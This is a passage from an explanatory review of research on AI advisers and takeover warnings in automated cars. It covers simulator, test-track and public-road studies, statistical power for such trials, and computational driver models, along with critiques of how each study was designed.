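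Another simulator experiment supports the idea that talk by itself has an effect. Cockram and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues (a different group from the one that proposed the Advisor, Co-Pilot and Guardian roles) had a language-model agent hold simple conversations with drivers during a long, monotonous drive. Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, showed more arousal with both frequent and infrequent conversations than with none. This is encouraging for sleepy drivers, but the driver watching a film in the roadworks example may already be wide awake, and an aroused driver does not necessarily know which lane is open.

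### Adapting to what the driver is doing

*Enjoy the Ride Consciously with CAWA* (Pakdamanian, Kraus and colleagues, 2022) tested a simpler form of adaptation. The CAWA (context-aware advisory warnings) system tells the driver to pay attention about 40 seconds before a takeover request. It chooses the type of warning to suit the driver's activity: a text message for someone playing a phone game, a vibrating seat for someone watching a film, speech for someone reading, and a windscreen display for someone having a conversation. The comparison system used speech every time.

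Twenty people tried both systems in varying order, and the analysis covers 19 of them. Each session had 12 genuine takeover requests and four false alarms. With the adapted warnings, drivers responded faster and strayed less from their lane. There was no significant difference in heart-rate variability or in how safe, disruptive or urgent drivers found the warnings.

This is reasonable evidence that adapting the type of warning helps, at least among young drivers in a simulator. It is not evidence that an early warning is better than none, because every driver received one. The design also ties each type of warning to one activity, so the windscreen display may have done well because people who are chatting can already see the road. Reading provides a check because drivers heard a spoken warning in both sessions, so the type of warning could not explain any difference between the systems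 during that activity.

Four of the 456 genuine takeovers failed, including one in which the driver was playing the phone game and hit an obstacle. Pakdamanian and colleagues excluded the failures from their analysis of takeover behaviour. Four failures are too few to show which system is safer, even if they all happened with the same one, but the warnings exist to prevent such failures, so a report should at least show how many happened with each system.

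*Driver Assistant* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to persuade drivers of a simulated Level 3 car to change what they were doing. The software received descriptions of the road and the driver's distractions, decided whether to speak, and wrote a short, friendly suggestion. The study compared this system with one that gave fixed messages such as "Construction zone approaching". The analysis covers 36 of the 40 participants, each of whom spent 20 minutes with each system. The table shows the average number of secondary tasks, such as reading tweets or reaching for something on the back seat, in each five-minute period.

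| Stretch of road | Fixed messages | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| No risk: clear weather, light traffic | 6.31 | 4.51 |
| Low risk: rain, slippery surface | 5.46 | 3.66 |
| Medium risk: roadworks, single lane | 5.20 | 3.80 |
| High risk: heavy evening traffic | 1.66 | 3.11 |

Across the four stretches combined, drivers did about 19% fewer secondary tasks with the persuasive system. They did 27% fewer at the roadworks but almost twice as many in the most dangerous stretch. Xiang and colleagues describe the behaviour under persuasion as more balanced across the risk levels. Balance is a doubtful goal for safety, though, because a driver at Level 3 can be distracted on an empty road but should put the phone down as traffic thickens. The fixed messages came closer to producing that pattern.

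One possible reason is the language model's style. After interviewing 20 drivers, the researchers told the model to avoid commands and not to stress bad consequences. People may like that style but take it less seriously in heavy traffic. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the two systems also differed in timing, wording and screen design. The paper does not mention varying the order of the drives, so boredom or practice could explain some of the difference. It also reports no takeover times or collisions, so it does not show whether drivers who did fewer tasks took over better.

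The test of when to speak was more careful. Three experienced drivers judged whether persuasion was needed in 30 written scenarios. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with GPT-4 at 0.66 to 0.72 and with each other at 0.79 to 0.87. GPT-4 was therefore somewhat worse than a typical driver in the group at judging when to speak, even though it had written the scenarios.

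### When ratings and driving disagree

Drivers' opinions can be a poor guide to whether an interface helps. According to Feng, a 2021 experiment by Colley and colleagues on how takeover requests should present information found that better ratings did not mean better situation awareness on objective measures.

The opposite can also happen. The EU-funded research project HADRIAN built an interface with a countdown to each takeover, a tutorial, lights, steering-wheel vibrations, and warnings for distracted drivers. In *The HADRIAN Novel Human-Machine Interface Prototype for Automated Driving*, Sekadakis, Kallidoni and colleagues compared 19 people who used it in a simulator with 20 who used a conventional interface. Both groups had 5 seconds to take over at Level 2 and 15 seconds at Level 3, but only the HADRIAN interface showed the time remaining.

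| Average per driver | Conventional | HADRIAN |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover time | 3.57 s | 4.56 s |
| Share of time distracted | 8.0% | 0.6% |
| Conflicts with other road users or obstacles | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Harsh braking events | 5.95 | 7.68 |
| Combined safety score | 91.9% | 95.0% |
| Combined score from drivers' ratings | 94.2% | 87.1% |

The large, statistically significant fall in distraction is to be expected from an interface that warns distracted drivers, so it mainly shows that the warnings work. Takeovers took a second longer, which Sekadakis and colleagues interpret as drivers making good use of the countdown. That could well be right, but the separate score for the safety of the takeover manoeuvre barely changed. They also conclude that the interface led to less harsh braking, whereas their table shows about 29% more harsh braking over the whole drive.

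The combined safety score depends heavily on the method. Data envelopment analysis, which economists use to compare the efficiency of firms, rates each driver against the best performers in the sample. A score of 95% is therefore not a probability of driving safely, and it would change if different people took part. The experiment also introduced all the new features at once, so its results might justify adopting the whole package but cannot show whether the countdown or the tutorial caused the improvement.

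Experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) show that a warning can change people's opinion of a car even when it drives no better. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026), each participant rode in a simulated Level 3 car four times, in light and heavy traffic, with and without a warning. In every ride, the car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely. When the time to collision fell below five seconds, the screen showed either an instruction to brake or nothing.

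| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 4.96 | 3.89 |
| Heavy traffic | 4.35 | 3.89 |

Drivers trusted "the system" more when it warned them, even though the car made the same mistake each time. This makes sense if they counted the warning as part of the system, since a car that warns of a problem is more useful than one that doesn't. The result doesn't show that they became better at judging the car's driving. They were asked about the system as a whole, so their answers can't separate trust in the warning from trust in the driving. An adviser's voice creates the same difficulty.

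The share of participants who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated car fell from 74% before the rides to 28% afterwards. Every ride contained a failure, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the failures from that of spending an hour in a simulator. Despite the paper's title, Correa-Jullian and colleagues leave reaction times, crashes and hard braking to future work. So far, these experiments show that failures and warnings affect trust and how they do so, but they have not established how trust influences takeovers.

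The sample shrank from 72 volunteers to 50 after the researchers removed sessions with invalid runs. They removed some because the simulation crashed, and those exclusions are probably harmless. They removed others because a driver switched the automation back on and it failed in an unintended way. Those drivers may have trusted the car more than average, so removing them could bias a study of trust.

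### How many drivers are enough

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in failed takeovers from 20% to 10%, with separate groups of drivers. The usual targets are an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real (the power) and a 5% chance of a false positive, counting differences in either direction. The number of drivers needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

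Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% limit and 0.84 to the 80% power. The result is 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.09) ÷ 0.01, or about 196 drivers per group. Four conditions would need 784 drivers. If the developer makes three comparisons with the adaptive adviser and tightens the 5% limit to account for them, each group needs about 262 drivers.

The published experiments are much smaller:

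| Experiment | Drivers analysed | Design |
|---|---|---|
| Pakdamanian and colleagues | 19 | Everyone tried both systems |
| Mahajan and colleagues | 24 | Everyone drove with and without the assistant |
| Xiang and colleagues | 36 | Everyone tried both systems |
| Sekadakis and colleagues | 39 | Groups of 20 and 19 |
| Correa-Jullian and colleagues | 50 | Everyone had all four rides |

An experiment with groups of 20 and 19 drivers would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%. With 20 drivers per group, the failure rate would have to fall from 50% to about 12% for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

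An experiment can need fewer drivers if each one drives both with and without the adviser, because each driver serves as their own comparison. To detect the same fall, it would need between 75 and 200 drivers. The lower figure assumes that nobody fails only with the adviser, and the higher one assumes that failing in one drive is unrelated to failing in the other. Even the lower figure is well above any sample in the table. Most of the experiments measured things like takeover time and trust, which vary by degree and can show large effects in small samples. But if a study as small as those in the table finds no difference in collisions, that is very weak evidence that the adviser doesn't affect them.

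Repeated takeovers by one driver also add less information than the same number by different drivers, because a driver's results tend to be similar. If each driver takes over four times and the correlation between a driver's results is 0.3, each group needs about 94 drivers instead of the 196 needed with one takeover each. The total number of takeovers per group rises to 376, and the later ones come from drivers who have had practice.

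The comparison between the adaptive adviser and the fixed warning needs the most drivers. If the true failure rates are 10% and 12%, as in the invented example, the formula gives about 3,800 drivers per group, which is more than any ordinary simulator study will recruit. A developer could instead compare a more sensitive measure, such as the time left before the barrier when the driver has changed lanes, and use failures mainly to check for serious harm. If the expected benefit over a recorded sentence is that small, the developer could also choose to use the recorded sentence.

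### From the simulator to the road

A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if it gives the same values as real driving. It has relative validity if the differences between conditions go in the same direction as in real driving and are of similar size. Suppose takeovers in a simulator last 3.5 seconds without an adviser and 2.5 seconds with one, and on the road they last 4.2 and 3.3 seconds. The simulator would have good relative validity for takeover time but poor absolute validity. Its results would be enough to choose between two advisers, but not to promise that drivers will take over within 2.5 seconds on the road.

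Researchers also have to show validity separately for each measure. Many simulators do not move, including the one at Nottingham, which is a real Audi TT in front of a curved screen. Drivers there cannot feel how hard they are braking, so peak braking is a less trustworthy measure than the moment when they look up. Graphics can also affect where drivers look. Drivers without the voice assistant looked longer in the rear-view mirror, which would normally be a good sign, but three of them indicated in the recordings that they were watching objects disappear into the distance, a software quirk that had made them curious.

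The lack of danger could affect even the comparison between conditions. Cockram and colleagues suggest that simulators may dampen people's responses because there is no real motion or perceived risk, and they ran their own study on a test track. A driver who watches the film to the end of the scene in a simulator might glance up every minute on a real motorway without any prompting. The silence group would then do better than it did in the simulator, and the adviser's advantage would shrink.

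Participants in simulator experiments also get more practice at takeovers than drivers on the road are likely to get. In the CAWA experiment, each takeover request came after about three and a half minutes of reading, gaming, talking or watching a film. Pakdamanian and colleagues acknowledge that participants could expect a request even though the timing varied. A Level 3 driver might go many trips without an urgent one. The meta-analysis of 129 studies found that people responded a second faster to their second takeover than to their first, a difference as large as many of the effects developers hope to see. If everyone drove first in silence and then with the adviser, practice alone could make the adviser appear to cut response times by a second.

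Varying the order balances the effect of practice across conditions, but it does not stop one drive from affecting the next. A driver who had the adviser first may keep looking up in the silent drive, which would make the adviser seem less useful than it is. The first takeover of each driver's first drive avoids both problems and is closest to what happens in a new car, so it should be the main result. Using a separate group of drivers for each condition also prevents one condition from affecting another, which makes the extra recruiting worthwhile.

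The participants were also younger, on average, than most buyers of expensive cars. Their average age was about 23 in the CAWA study, 26 at UCLA and in the *Driver Assistant* study, and 30 at Nottingham. Four of the 28 people who turned up at Nottingham had to stop because of suspected simulator sickness. A developer could recruit likely buyers and then repeat the two simplest conditions, silence and the fixed warning, on a test track. If the difference between them disappeared or reversed on the track, the simulator results for the adaptive adviser would be hard to rely on.

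## Test tracks, public roads and everyday driving

A simulator can show that an adviser helps people who know they are in no danger. To find out whether it helps in a moving car, developers usually start on a closed track, continue with supervised trials on public roads, and then collect records from people who use the adviser in their own cars. The driving becomes more realistic at each step, but testers have less control, and more of the people at risk never agreed to take part.

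| Step | Backup for the participant | Roadworks | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed track | Safety driver | Foam barriers that the testers place | Testers can plant it if following it cannot hurt anyone |
| Supervised road trial | Safety driver | Real ones, on a route the testers know | Only the adviser's own mistakes |
| Everyday driving | None | Whatever the driver meets | Only the adviser's own mistakes |

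### Safety drivers, stopping rules and staged hazards

A safety driver is a trained person in the car who can take control if the participant or the automation makes a dangerous mistake. When the safety driver intervenes, the testers can't see what the participant would have done next. The testers therefore have to decide in advance when the safety driver should step in, and count each intervention as a failed takeover.

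The car's stopping distance limits how late the safety driver can step in. Suppose the safety driver takes 0.7 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². From 100 km/h, the car needs about 68 metres to stop. Two seconds before reaching a solid barrier, it has only 56 metres left, so the safety driver would have to step in at three seconds, with 83 metres left. That rule would have ended Mia's takeover in the earlier example before she swerved. With a foam barrier, the testers could let her continue and see whether she avoided it.

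Safety drivers can also bias a comparison without meaning to. If they think the adviser works, they may wait an extra half-second before intervening when a driver has it. Keeping safety drivers from knowing who has the adviser would help, but this is hard when they sit beside someone who is talking to it.

A trial also needs rules for stopping altogether. For example, the testers could pause it if the safety driver has to step in for two or more of the first 20 participants. This rule would pause the trial unnecessarily about 6% of the time if the true intervention rate were 2%, and would pause it about 93% of the time if the true rate were 20%. Some events should stop a trial the first time they happen, such as the adviser telling a driver in real traffic to keep watching a film when they need to take over. Someone outside the development team should decide when to restart.

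Testers shouldn't stage a hazard on a public road or deliberately tell a driver to merge into the wrong lane, because other road users haven't agreed to take the risk. On a track they can do both, with foam barriers, low speeds and plenty of empty space. Revealing which message will be false would ruin the test, but testers can tell participants beforehand that the adviser makes mistakes and that unexpected things may happen, then explain everything afterwards. After a Wizard-of-Oz study, they should also explain that a person was controlling the car, because participants may believe it was driving itself. Researchers who make participants sleepy for a study should not let them drive straight home.

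### Two minutes with Zoe

Cockram and colleagues tested a language-model agent on a closed track in Australia. Forty people each spent about 50 minutes in a Renault Zoe adapted for Level 3, which drove itself round the track with a safety driver beside them. Near the end of the drive, the agent (also called Zoe) talked to 25 of them for 120 seconds. The other 15 heard nothing during the drive and tried the agent afterwards.

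The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate its side of the conversation live. It asked drivers what they could see around them or whether they had noticed any wildlife. Its instructions were to keep tasks to a few seconds, remind drivers that the road came first, and stop if it became a distraction.

Participants rated their sleepiness aloud on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep).

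| Average sleepiness | With the agent (25) | Without it (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the automated driving | 3.16 | 3.13 |
| After about 43 minutes, before the conversation | 4.52 | 4.07 |
| After about 50 minutes | 3.40 | 4.67 |

The difference of 1.27 points at the end is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 2.4 points, so the benefit could be substantial or barely noticeable. A rating of 5 means neither alert nor sleepy, so the average driver was still slightly on the alert side before the agent spoke. The experiment provides reasonable evidence that a short conversation makes bored drivers more alert, but much weaker evidence about drivers who are nodding off. Drivers gave the final rating straight after the conversation, so the experiment didn't measure how long the effect lasts.

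Cockram and colleagues acknowledge that asking people about sleepiness can itself wake them up, and they had participants practise the ratings beforehand to reduce this effect. Both groups answered the same questions, so the interruption cannot explain the difference between them. Expectations might explain some of it, since drivers may be reluctant to tell the safety driver they are sleepy a minute after an agent has asked them about feeling alert. The study also had no generic-talk condition, so chatting about an unrelated topic such as football might have worked equally well.

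The video recordings partly support the ratings. Before the conversation, drivers yawned, blinked slowly, tapped their thighs and fiddled with their hair. During and after it, the group with the agent made fewer restless movements and looked around more, and some people laughed or joked. Some yawning and slow blinking continued. The control group did not show these changes. The researchers had no eye-tracking data in this analysis, and anyone coding the videos could see who was talking to an agent.

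One driver touched the steering wheel when the voice started, then relaxed on realising it was not a takeover request. An adviser's first words evidently need to sound different from a takeover request, or they could prompt a driver to grab the wheel unnecessarily.

In the interviews, almost everyone thought the agent helped with alertness, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the interviewers explained what the agent was for before asking about its effect. Participants disagreed about whether they would want it. Some wanted only brief safety messages, while others wanted games, music or company. One participant found it "alerting, but, yeah, really boring". Complaints about distraction were more common among people who had not become sleepier during the drive, which is a good reason to check whether a driver needs waking before starting a conversation.

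The unequal group sizes are only a small problem, because a split of 25 and 15 gives about the same precision as an equal split of 37 or 38 people. The printed average ages are a bigger problem. They are 53 with the agent and 55.2 without, which can't both be right because the overall average is 56.8. The ages listed in the paper's appendix give averages of 58.4 with the agent, 54.0 without and 56.75 overall, so the printed group averages are wrong and the agent group was about four years older. More than half of the participants were at least 65, so the sample complements the young ones in the simulator experiments, although Cockram and colleagues note that automated driving may make older drivers less sleepy.

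GPT-4 is now an old model, and the agent's response time varied with the network connection. A newer model would probably sound less like a recording, which was a complaint about the agent. But it might not wake people more effectively, since the simulator study at Nottingham also found lower sleepiness with recorded messages.

The drive ended with a planned takeover about 90 seconds after the lap with the conversation, but the paper does not cover it. The study therefore supports the claim that talking to an agent makes drivers feel more alert in a real car, but it does not show that they took over any better.

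### MEDIATOR on the road

MEDIATOR, an EU-funded project that ran from 2019 to 2023, built a system that compares how fit the driver and the automation are to drive, then recommends which should be in control. The system also shows a countdown to the next change of control and tries to rouse distracted or tired drivers. Fiorentino, Ahlström and colleagues (2023) report on three road studies in *Results of the on-road studies*. The project published its computer simulations and driving-simulator experiments separately.

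| Road study | Participants | Who controlled the car | What it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 16 people new to the system | A professional driver | Opinions of the interface |
| Sweden, first study | 50 people new to the system | A professional driver | The full interface against a simple one |
| Sweden, second study | 7 company test drivers | The participant, with a Level 2 system | Repeated use of a working prototype |

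The first two were Wizard-of-Oz studies in a right-hand-drive Jeep. A professional drove, and the participant sat on the left with a dummy steering wheel and pedals. The Italian participants liked and trusted the interface on a 46 km drive, and the team used their criticisms to choose what to test in Sweden.

The first Swedish study is the most informative because it compared the full interface with a simple one that relied mainly on icons and sounds. With the full interface, people spent less time distracted, and their longest continuous distraction was shorter. They also preferred and better understood its takeover procedure, which explained why they had to take over. The HADRIAN simulator experiment also found a fall in distraction, but neither study can separate the effect of the warnings from that of the countdown.

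Tiredness developed in the same way with both interfaces. Fiorentino and colleagues found signs that alerts during a change of control slightly reduced tiredness from a dull task, but not tiredness from lack of sleep. This fits the Zoe result, in which a conversation helped mildly bored people. A developer shouldn't assume that alerts or conversation would help a driver who has slept only three hours.

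The participants had no working controls, so these two studies could not measure takeover quality. They could record where participants looked and whether they understood what was happening, but a participant who steered into the closed lane would only have turned a dummy wheel while the professional carried on driving. In a simulator, participants do control the car, but the driving is simulated.

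In the second Swedish study, seven people drove the same one-hour route ten times over several weeks, in a Volvo XC90 with working Level 2 automation. Fiorentino and colleagues describe them as professional drivers. *Towards self-aware vehicle automation for improved usability and safer automation mediation* (De Campos, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) adds that they had experience of developing safety systems and worked for Veoneer, Zenseact or Autoliv, companies with staff on the research team. Their favourable opinions therefore don't tell us much about ordinary buyers. Their complaint that the distraction warning was too sensitive is more persuasive, because they were used to prototypes.

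The drivers looked at MEDIATOR's display less as the weeks went by. They may have learned to use it without staring at it. But the distraction warnings were on only in the last four drives, so they may also have looked at the display less because the car warned them when they looked away from the road. Varying the order of the versions between drivers would have helped to separate these explanations.

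To let the prototype predict when the Volvo's automation would stop being available, De Campos and colleagues recorded 20 hours of driving on one route. They labelled features such as lane markings and roundabouts and compared them with the times when the automation was available. The initial rules allowed automation on motorways and rural roads with a visible centre line, no sharp bends and no turns. The team then checked the predictions against 16 hours of driving on a second route before the 70 hours with the seven drivers.

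This is a practical way to give an adviser advance notice, because a carmaker can do it without access to the inner workings of a supplier's automation. However, the system relied on road features stored beforehand and had no live weather or traffic information in the car. It could announce a roundabout on its map, but roadworks that appeared overnight are harder to announce, and a driver watching a film needs warning of those most.

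### Taking over in real traffic

Linda Pipkorn, Marco Dozza and Emma Tivesten studied where drivers look before and after a takeover request (*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving on Public Roads*, 2022). In their Wizard-of-Oz experiment on public roads, 30 participants each received four requests. The requests first drew their eyes to the instrument cluster instead of the road. Their attention to the road ahead took more than 15 seconds to return to the level seen in manual driving.

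That is longer than the ten seconds in the UN rules. Some drivers may be driving safely before 15 seconds have passed, because a glance at the instruments can be a sensible way to check who is in control. But a driver who is already steering past the cones may still be looking at the road less than usual. A spoken adviser might help by telling the driver what to look for without giving them anything to read. This would be fairly easy to test by using the same requests with and without speech.

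People seem to take over faster on real roads than in simulators. Alexander Eriksson, Victoria Banks and Neville Stanton compared non-urgent takeovers by 26 people in a simulator and 12 in a Tesla on public roads (*Transition to Manual*, 2017). Drivers generally resumed control faster in the Tesla, but the results from the two settings were strongly correlated. The correlation is encouraging for developers who use simulators to compare interfaces. The faster takeovers in the Tesla suggest that an adviser may have less room to speed people up on the road than simulator results imply.

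Pipkorn and colleagues had also staged a takeover at roadworks on a test track (*Automation Aftereffects*, 2021). Seventeen people followed a car that changed lanes to reveal the roadworks. They did this twice while driving manually, once after a short period of automated driving and once after a long one. Everyone switched the automation off well before the roadworks, and nobody crashed. After automation, they steered no later than in manual driving, but they drove slightly faster and accelerated a little harder. Simulator studies had found larger after-effects. The difference may be due to the realism of the track, or to the takeover request coming before the roadworks were visible.

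If all 17 drivers cope on the track without advice, the test cannot show whether an adviser would reduce the number who fail. The testers would have to make the scene harder, within the limits on staging hazards, or compare something more sensitive, such as how early drivers check their mirrors.

### Thousands of ordinary takeovers

Everyday driving provides far more takeovers than staged trials do. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. Each record runs from 10 seconds before the assistance switched off to 10 seconds after, and combines video of the road with the car's speed, the driver's inputs and data on the vehicle ahead. The records show what drivers do without an advisory AI.

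The researchers first removed takeovers in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. That left 6,206 in which the car stayed in its lane or followed another vehicle. Classifying takeovers is not always easy. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels, the new labels matched the original ones 79% of the time.

In 65.6% of takeovers with braking or steering, drivers started to act before the assistance switched off, although the typical gap was under a tenth of a second. Danger often increased after the driver took control. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the shortest time to collision was lower in the next five seconds than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the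 assistance switched off.

This is partly a matter of physics. While the car is closing on the one ahead, time to collision keeps falling until the difference in braking between the two cars exceeds:

closing speed² ÷ gap

For a car closing at 10 m/s on a vehicle 30 metres ahead, that is 3.3 m/s². A driver needs a moment to press the pedal that hard, so a low point just after the switch is normal and does not prove that taking over was a mistake. Wang and Zhou point out that the records cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

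The main lesson for testing an adviser is to keep measuring after the handover, because in many of these cases the most dangerous moment comes after the driver has taken control. The adviser should probably also avoid starting a new sentence in the seconds after the handover, unless it is about something the driver has missed.

Wang and Zhou also looked for signs that a driver was about to take over. They fitted a model of how people brake after a takeover:

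braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × (closing speed ÷ gap)

Speeds are in metres per second, the gap is in metres and braking is in m/s². This version leaves out the 0.34-second delay in the full model. For a car travelling at 100 km/h, 40 metres behind another and closing at 5 m/s, it gives braking of about 2.1 m/s². With a 20-metre gap, it gives about 4.9 m/s².

They then compared what this typical driver would do with what the assistance did before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to step in when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the gap, than it would have under the model of human braking. An adviser could use this to spot moments when a driver is likely to be uncomfortable. But the comparison raised the prediction score only from 0.756 to 0.765, where 0.5 is guessing. The sampling also doesn't allow an estimate of false alarms per hour, which an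 adviser's developer would need.

The drivers in the sample probably know more about automation than most, because the recordings come from the research team and from volunteers who run openpilot, an open-source driving system. Five people accounted for about a quarter of the takeovers in the main prediction analysis. Each of the 16,446 records is also built around a takeover, so the sample leaves out the cases an adviser is supposed to help with, where a driver should have intervened but kept looking at their phone.

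### What longer use reveals

Records of continuous driving can fill some of these gaps, and they are the only realistic way to observe rare failures. If an adviser gave dangerous permission once in every 10,000 hours, a study the size of the Zoe study, which involved about 33 hours of driving, would have a 0.3% chance of recording the error. A thousand cars driven for an hour a day would cover 30,000 hours in a month and have a 95% chance of recording it at least once. The developer would still have to recognise it in the records, which is difficult if nothing goes wrong afterwards.

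Long-term records can also show whether drivers stop listening to the adviser. This requires following everyone who started using it, because the most annoyed drivers switch it off. In an invented example, 60% of 1,000 drivers look up when the adviser speaks in the first week. Twenty weeks later, 400 have switched it off, and 70% of the other 600 look up. A report on active users would show a rise from 60% to 70%, but at most 42% of the original drivers could now be prompted by the adviser to look up at a hazard.

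Misuse is also easier to find in private cars. Few people would watch a film in a Level 2 car with a safety driver beside them, but some might once they are alone and the adviser has been right for a month. Road video and speed data would not reveal this, so the developer would need a camera pointing at the driver. That requires the driver's consent, and those who agree may be the least likely to misuse the system.

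### Why helpful advice can look harmful

Everyday records are much less reliable for measuring whether advice helps. The simulator section showed how useless prompts can look effective if the adviser mainly speaks in easy scenes. A good adviser is more likely to have the opposite problem, because it speaks when there is a reason to. Here are some invented results for approaches to roadworks:

| | Adviser speaks | Adviser stays silent |
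|---|---|---|
| Easy approaches | 1 failure in 100 (1%) | 18 failures in 900 (2%) |
| Hard approaches | 90 failures in 900 (10%) | 20 failures in 100 (20%) |
| All approaches | 91 failures in 1,000 (9.1%) | 38 failures in 1,000 (3.8%) |

The advice halves the failure rate in both kinds of approach, but the totals make it look more than twice as dangerous as silence.

If the adviser recorded how likely it was to speak each time, the developer can correct for this. In the example, it speaks in 10% of easy approaches and 90% of hard ones. Dividing each count of failures by the probability of what the adviser did estimates how many there would have been if it had always done the same thing:

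- always speaking: 1 ÷ 0.1 + 90 ÷ 0.9 = 110 failures in 2,000 approaches, or 5.5%
- always silent: 18 ÷ 0.9 + 20 ÷ 0.1 = 220 failures in 2,000 approaches, or 11%

The correction works only if the adviser sometimes stays silent in hard approaches and sometimes speaks in easy ones, and if the recorded probabilities account for everything that influenced both its decision to speak and the outcome. If the adviser speaks more often to drivers who look drowsy but the log contains data only about the road, the advice will look worse than it is even after the correction.

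Part of the MEDIATOR evidence on tiredness has a related weakness. Fiorentino and colleagues plot tiredness separately for drives with an alert and drives in which the system detected no need for one. An alert follows a high reading, and unusually high readings tend to be followed by lower ones even without intervention. The change of control that accompanied the alert could also have woken the driver. Some of the apparent benefit may therefore not be due to the alert.

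Randomising is again the most convincing approach. When advice is helpful but not urgent, such as "roadworks in two kilometres", the adviser could withhold it a random 10% of the time, provided that the drivers have agreed and the normal takeover request still follows. It should never withhold a warning that a driver may need to avoid a crash. To test these warnings, a developer could introduce the adviser in randomly chosen cars first and compare them with the cars still waiting for it, counting every car whether or not its owner leaves the adviser on.

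## Driver models and statistics as evidence before the system exists

Road data can show what an adviser does only once it is in the car. Before that, simulated drivers and fairly simple statistics can help a developer decide whether the idea is worth building. Both mix measurements with guesses, so the developer has to keep track of which is which.

### Replaying a scene with a simulated driver

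In a counterfactual simulation, the developer takes a recorded traffic scene, replaces the person at the wheel with a computer model of a driver, and runs the scene with and without advice. Only the advice differs between the two versions, so it must have caused any difference in the outcome. Most driver models include random variation, so the developer runs each version thousands of times and compares how often the car crashes.

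The surrounding traffic also needs models, because a recorded lorry would follow its original path even if that meant driving through a simulated car that braked earlier than the real one. The developer should also replay uneventful drives, because replaying only crashes can show the harm that advice prevents but not the harm it causes.

Evidence-accumulation models are a common choice for the driver. They assume that a person gathers evidence of danger until it reaches a threshold, then acts. For braking, the evidence usually comes from looming, which is how quickly an obstacle grows in the driver's view. In a simple version without random variation, the evidence grows each second by:

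closing speed ÷ gap

It grows only while the driver is looking at the road. Suppose the car is travelling at 100 km/h and the driver is watching the film when the takeover request sounds, ten seconds before the car would reach the barrier. The thresholds and the times at which the driver looks up are invented.

| Simulated driver | Looks up at | Threshold | Brakes at | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
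| No advice | 4.0 s | 0.5 | 6.4 s | 101 m |
| "Please look ahead" | 1.0 s | 0.5 | 4.5 s | 152 m |
| "Left lane closed ahead" | 1.0 s | 0.3 | 3.3 s | 185 m |
| "Your lane is clear" (wrong) | 1.0 s | 1.0 | 6.7 s | 92 m |

The wrong advice makes the driver look up three seconds sooner but brake slightly later than with no advice. This happens only because the table assumes that false reassurance doubles the threshold. Researchers can use the model to work out the consequences of that assumption, but they need an experiment with people to find out whether it is true.

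In *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?* (2020), Giulio Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues tested whether models of this family could predict how quickly people in a simulator would brake when adaptive cruise control stopped reacting to the car ahead without warning. The models correctly predicted that people would brake sooner in more urgent situations, and later with adaptive cruise control than with ordinary cruise control. But the predicted times were too long, and the researchers had to refit the models to the new data. A developer should therefore trust such a model's ranking of two designs more than its predicted times. Because the drivers got no warning, the experiment did not test the models on any kind of advice.

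### A model that steers and brakes at roadworks

Many models of driver psychology predict a decision without producing the steering and pedal movements that follow. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, built one that drives the car after the takeover. "Bounded rationality" means that the simulated driver has sensible goals but limited abilities. It misjudges distances, overreacts to looming obstacles and acts after a delay of up to two seconds. The typical error in judging the distance to another vehicle is the smaller of these two values:

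- √(σ₀² + (k × distance)²), where σ₀ is the error at close range and k sets how fast it grows
- σmax, an upper limit of at most five metres

The model learned to drive by trial and error in a simulator, over 100 million steps, without data from real people. During a takeover, it adapts to the person driving. It compares the last half-second of their driving with 20 simulated versions, each with different limitations. It then gives more weight to the versions that match best and predicts the next three seconds of driving.

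The experiment closely resembled the roadworks example. Forty-one people aged 20 to 35 each took control 32 times in a simulator built around the cockpit of a real BYD. The car was travelling at 100 km/h towards roadworks that closed the leftmost lane, and drivers got four to ten seconds' notice. Before each request to take over, they watched a video, played a phone game, read a book or monitored the road. The figures in the paper imply that about 350 of the 1,312 takeovers, or 27%, ended in a collision, so this test was much harder than most.

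Sun and colleagues checked how often the model predicted a collision in 200 of the takeovers that ended in one.

| Method | At least 0.5 s before | At least 1 s before | At least 2 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive driver model | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Simulated driver without human limitations | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Every vehicle keeps its speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

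In one randomly chosen case, a driver braked for the roadworks, moved right and collided with a vehicle coming up from behind. The model first predicted the collision 2.6 seconds before it happened.

These results don't measure false alarms, because all 200 takeovers ended in a collision. A model that predicted a collision every time would have scored 100%. This model needs testing on the 960 or so takeovers that went well before anyone uses it to trigger warnings.

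Sun and colleagues also compared the model's estimates with eye tracking. When the model inferred that a driver was judging distances unusually badly, the driver's eye movements were unusual at least 75% of the time, on average. But any overlap in time counted as a match, and gaze was classed as unusual for at least a third of each session. Chance alone would produce many matches, and the paper doesn't estimate how many.

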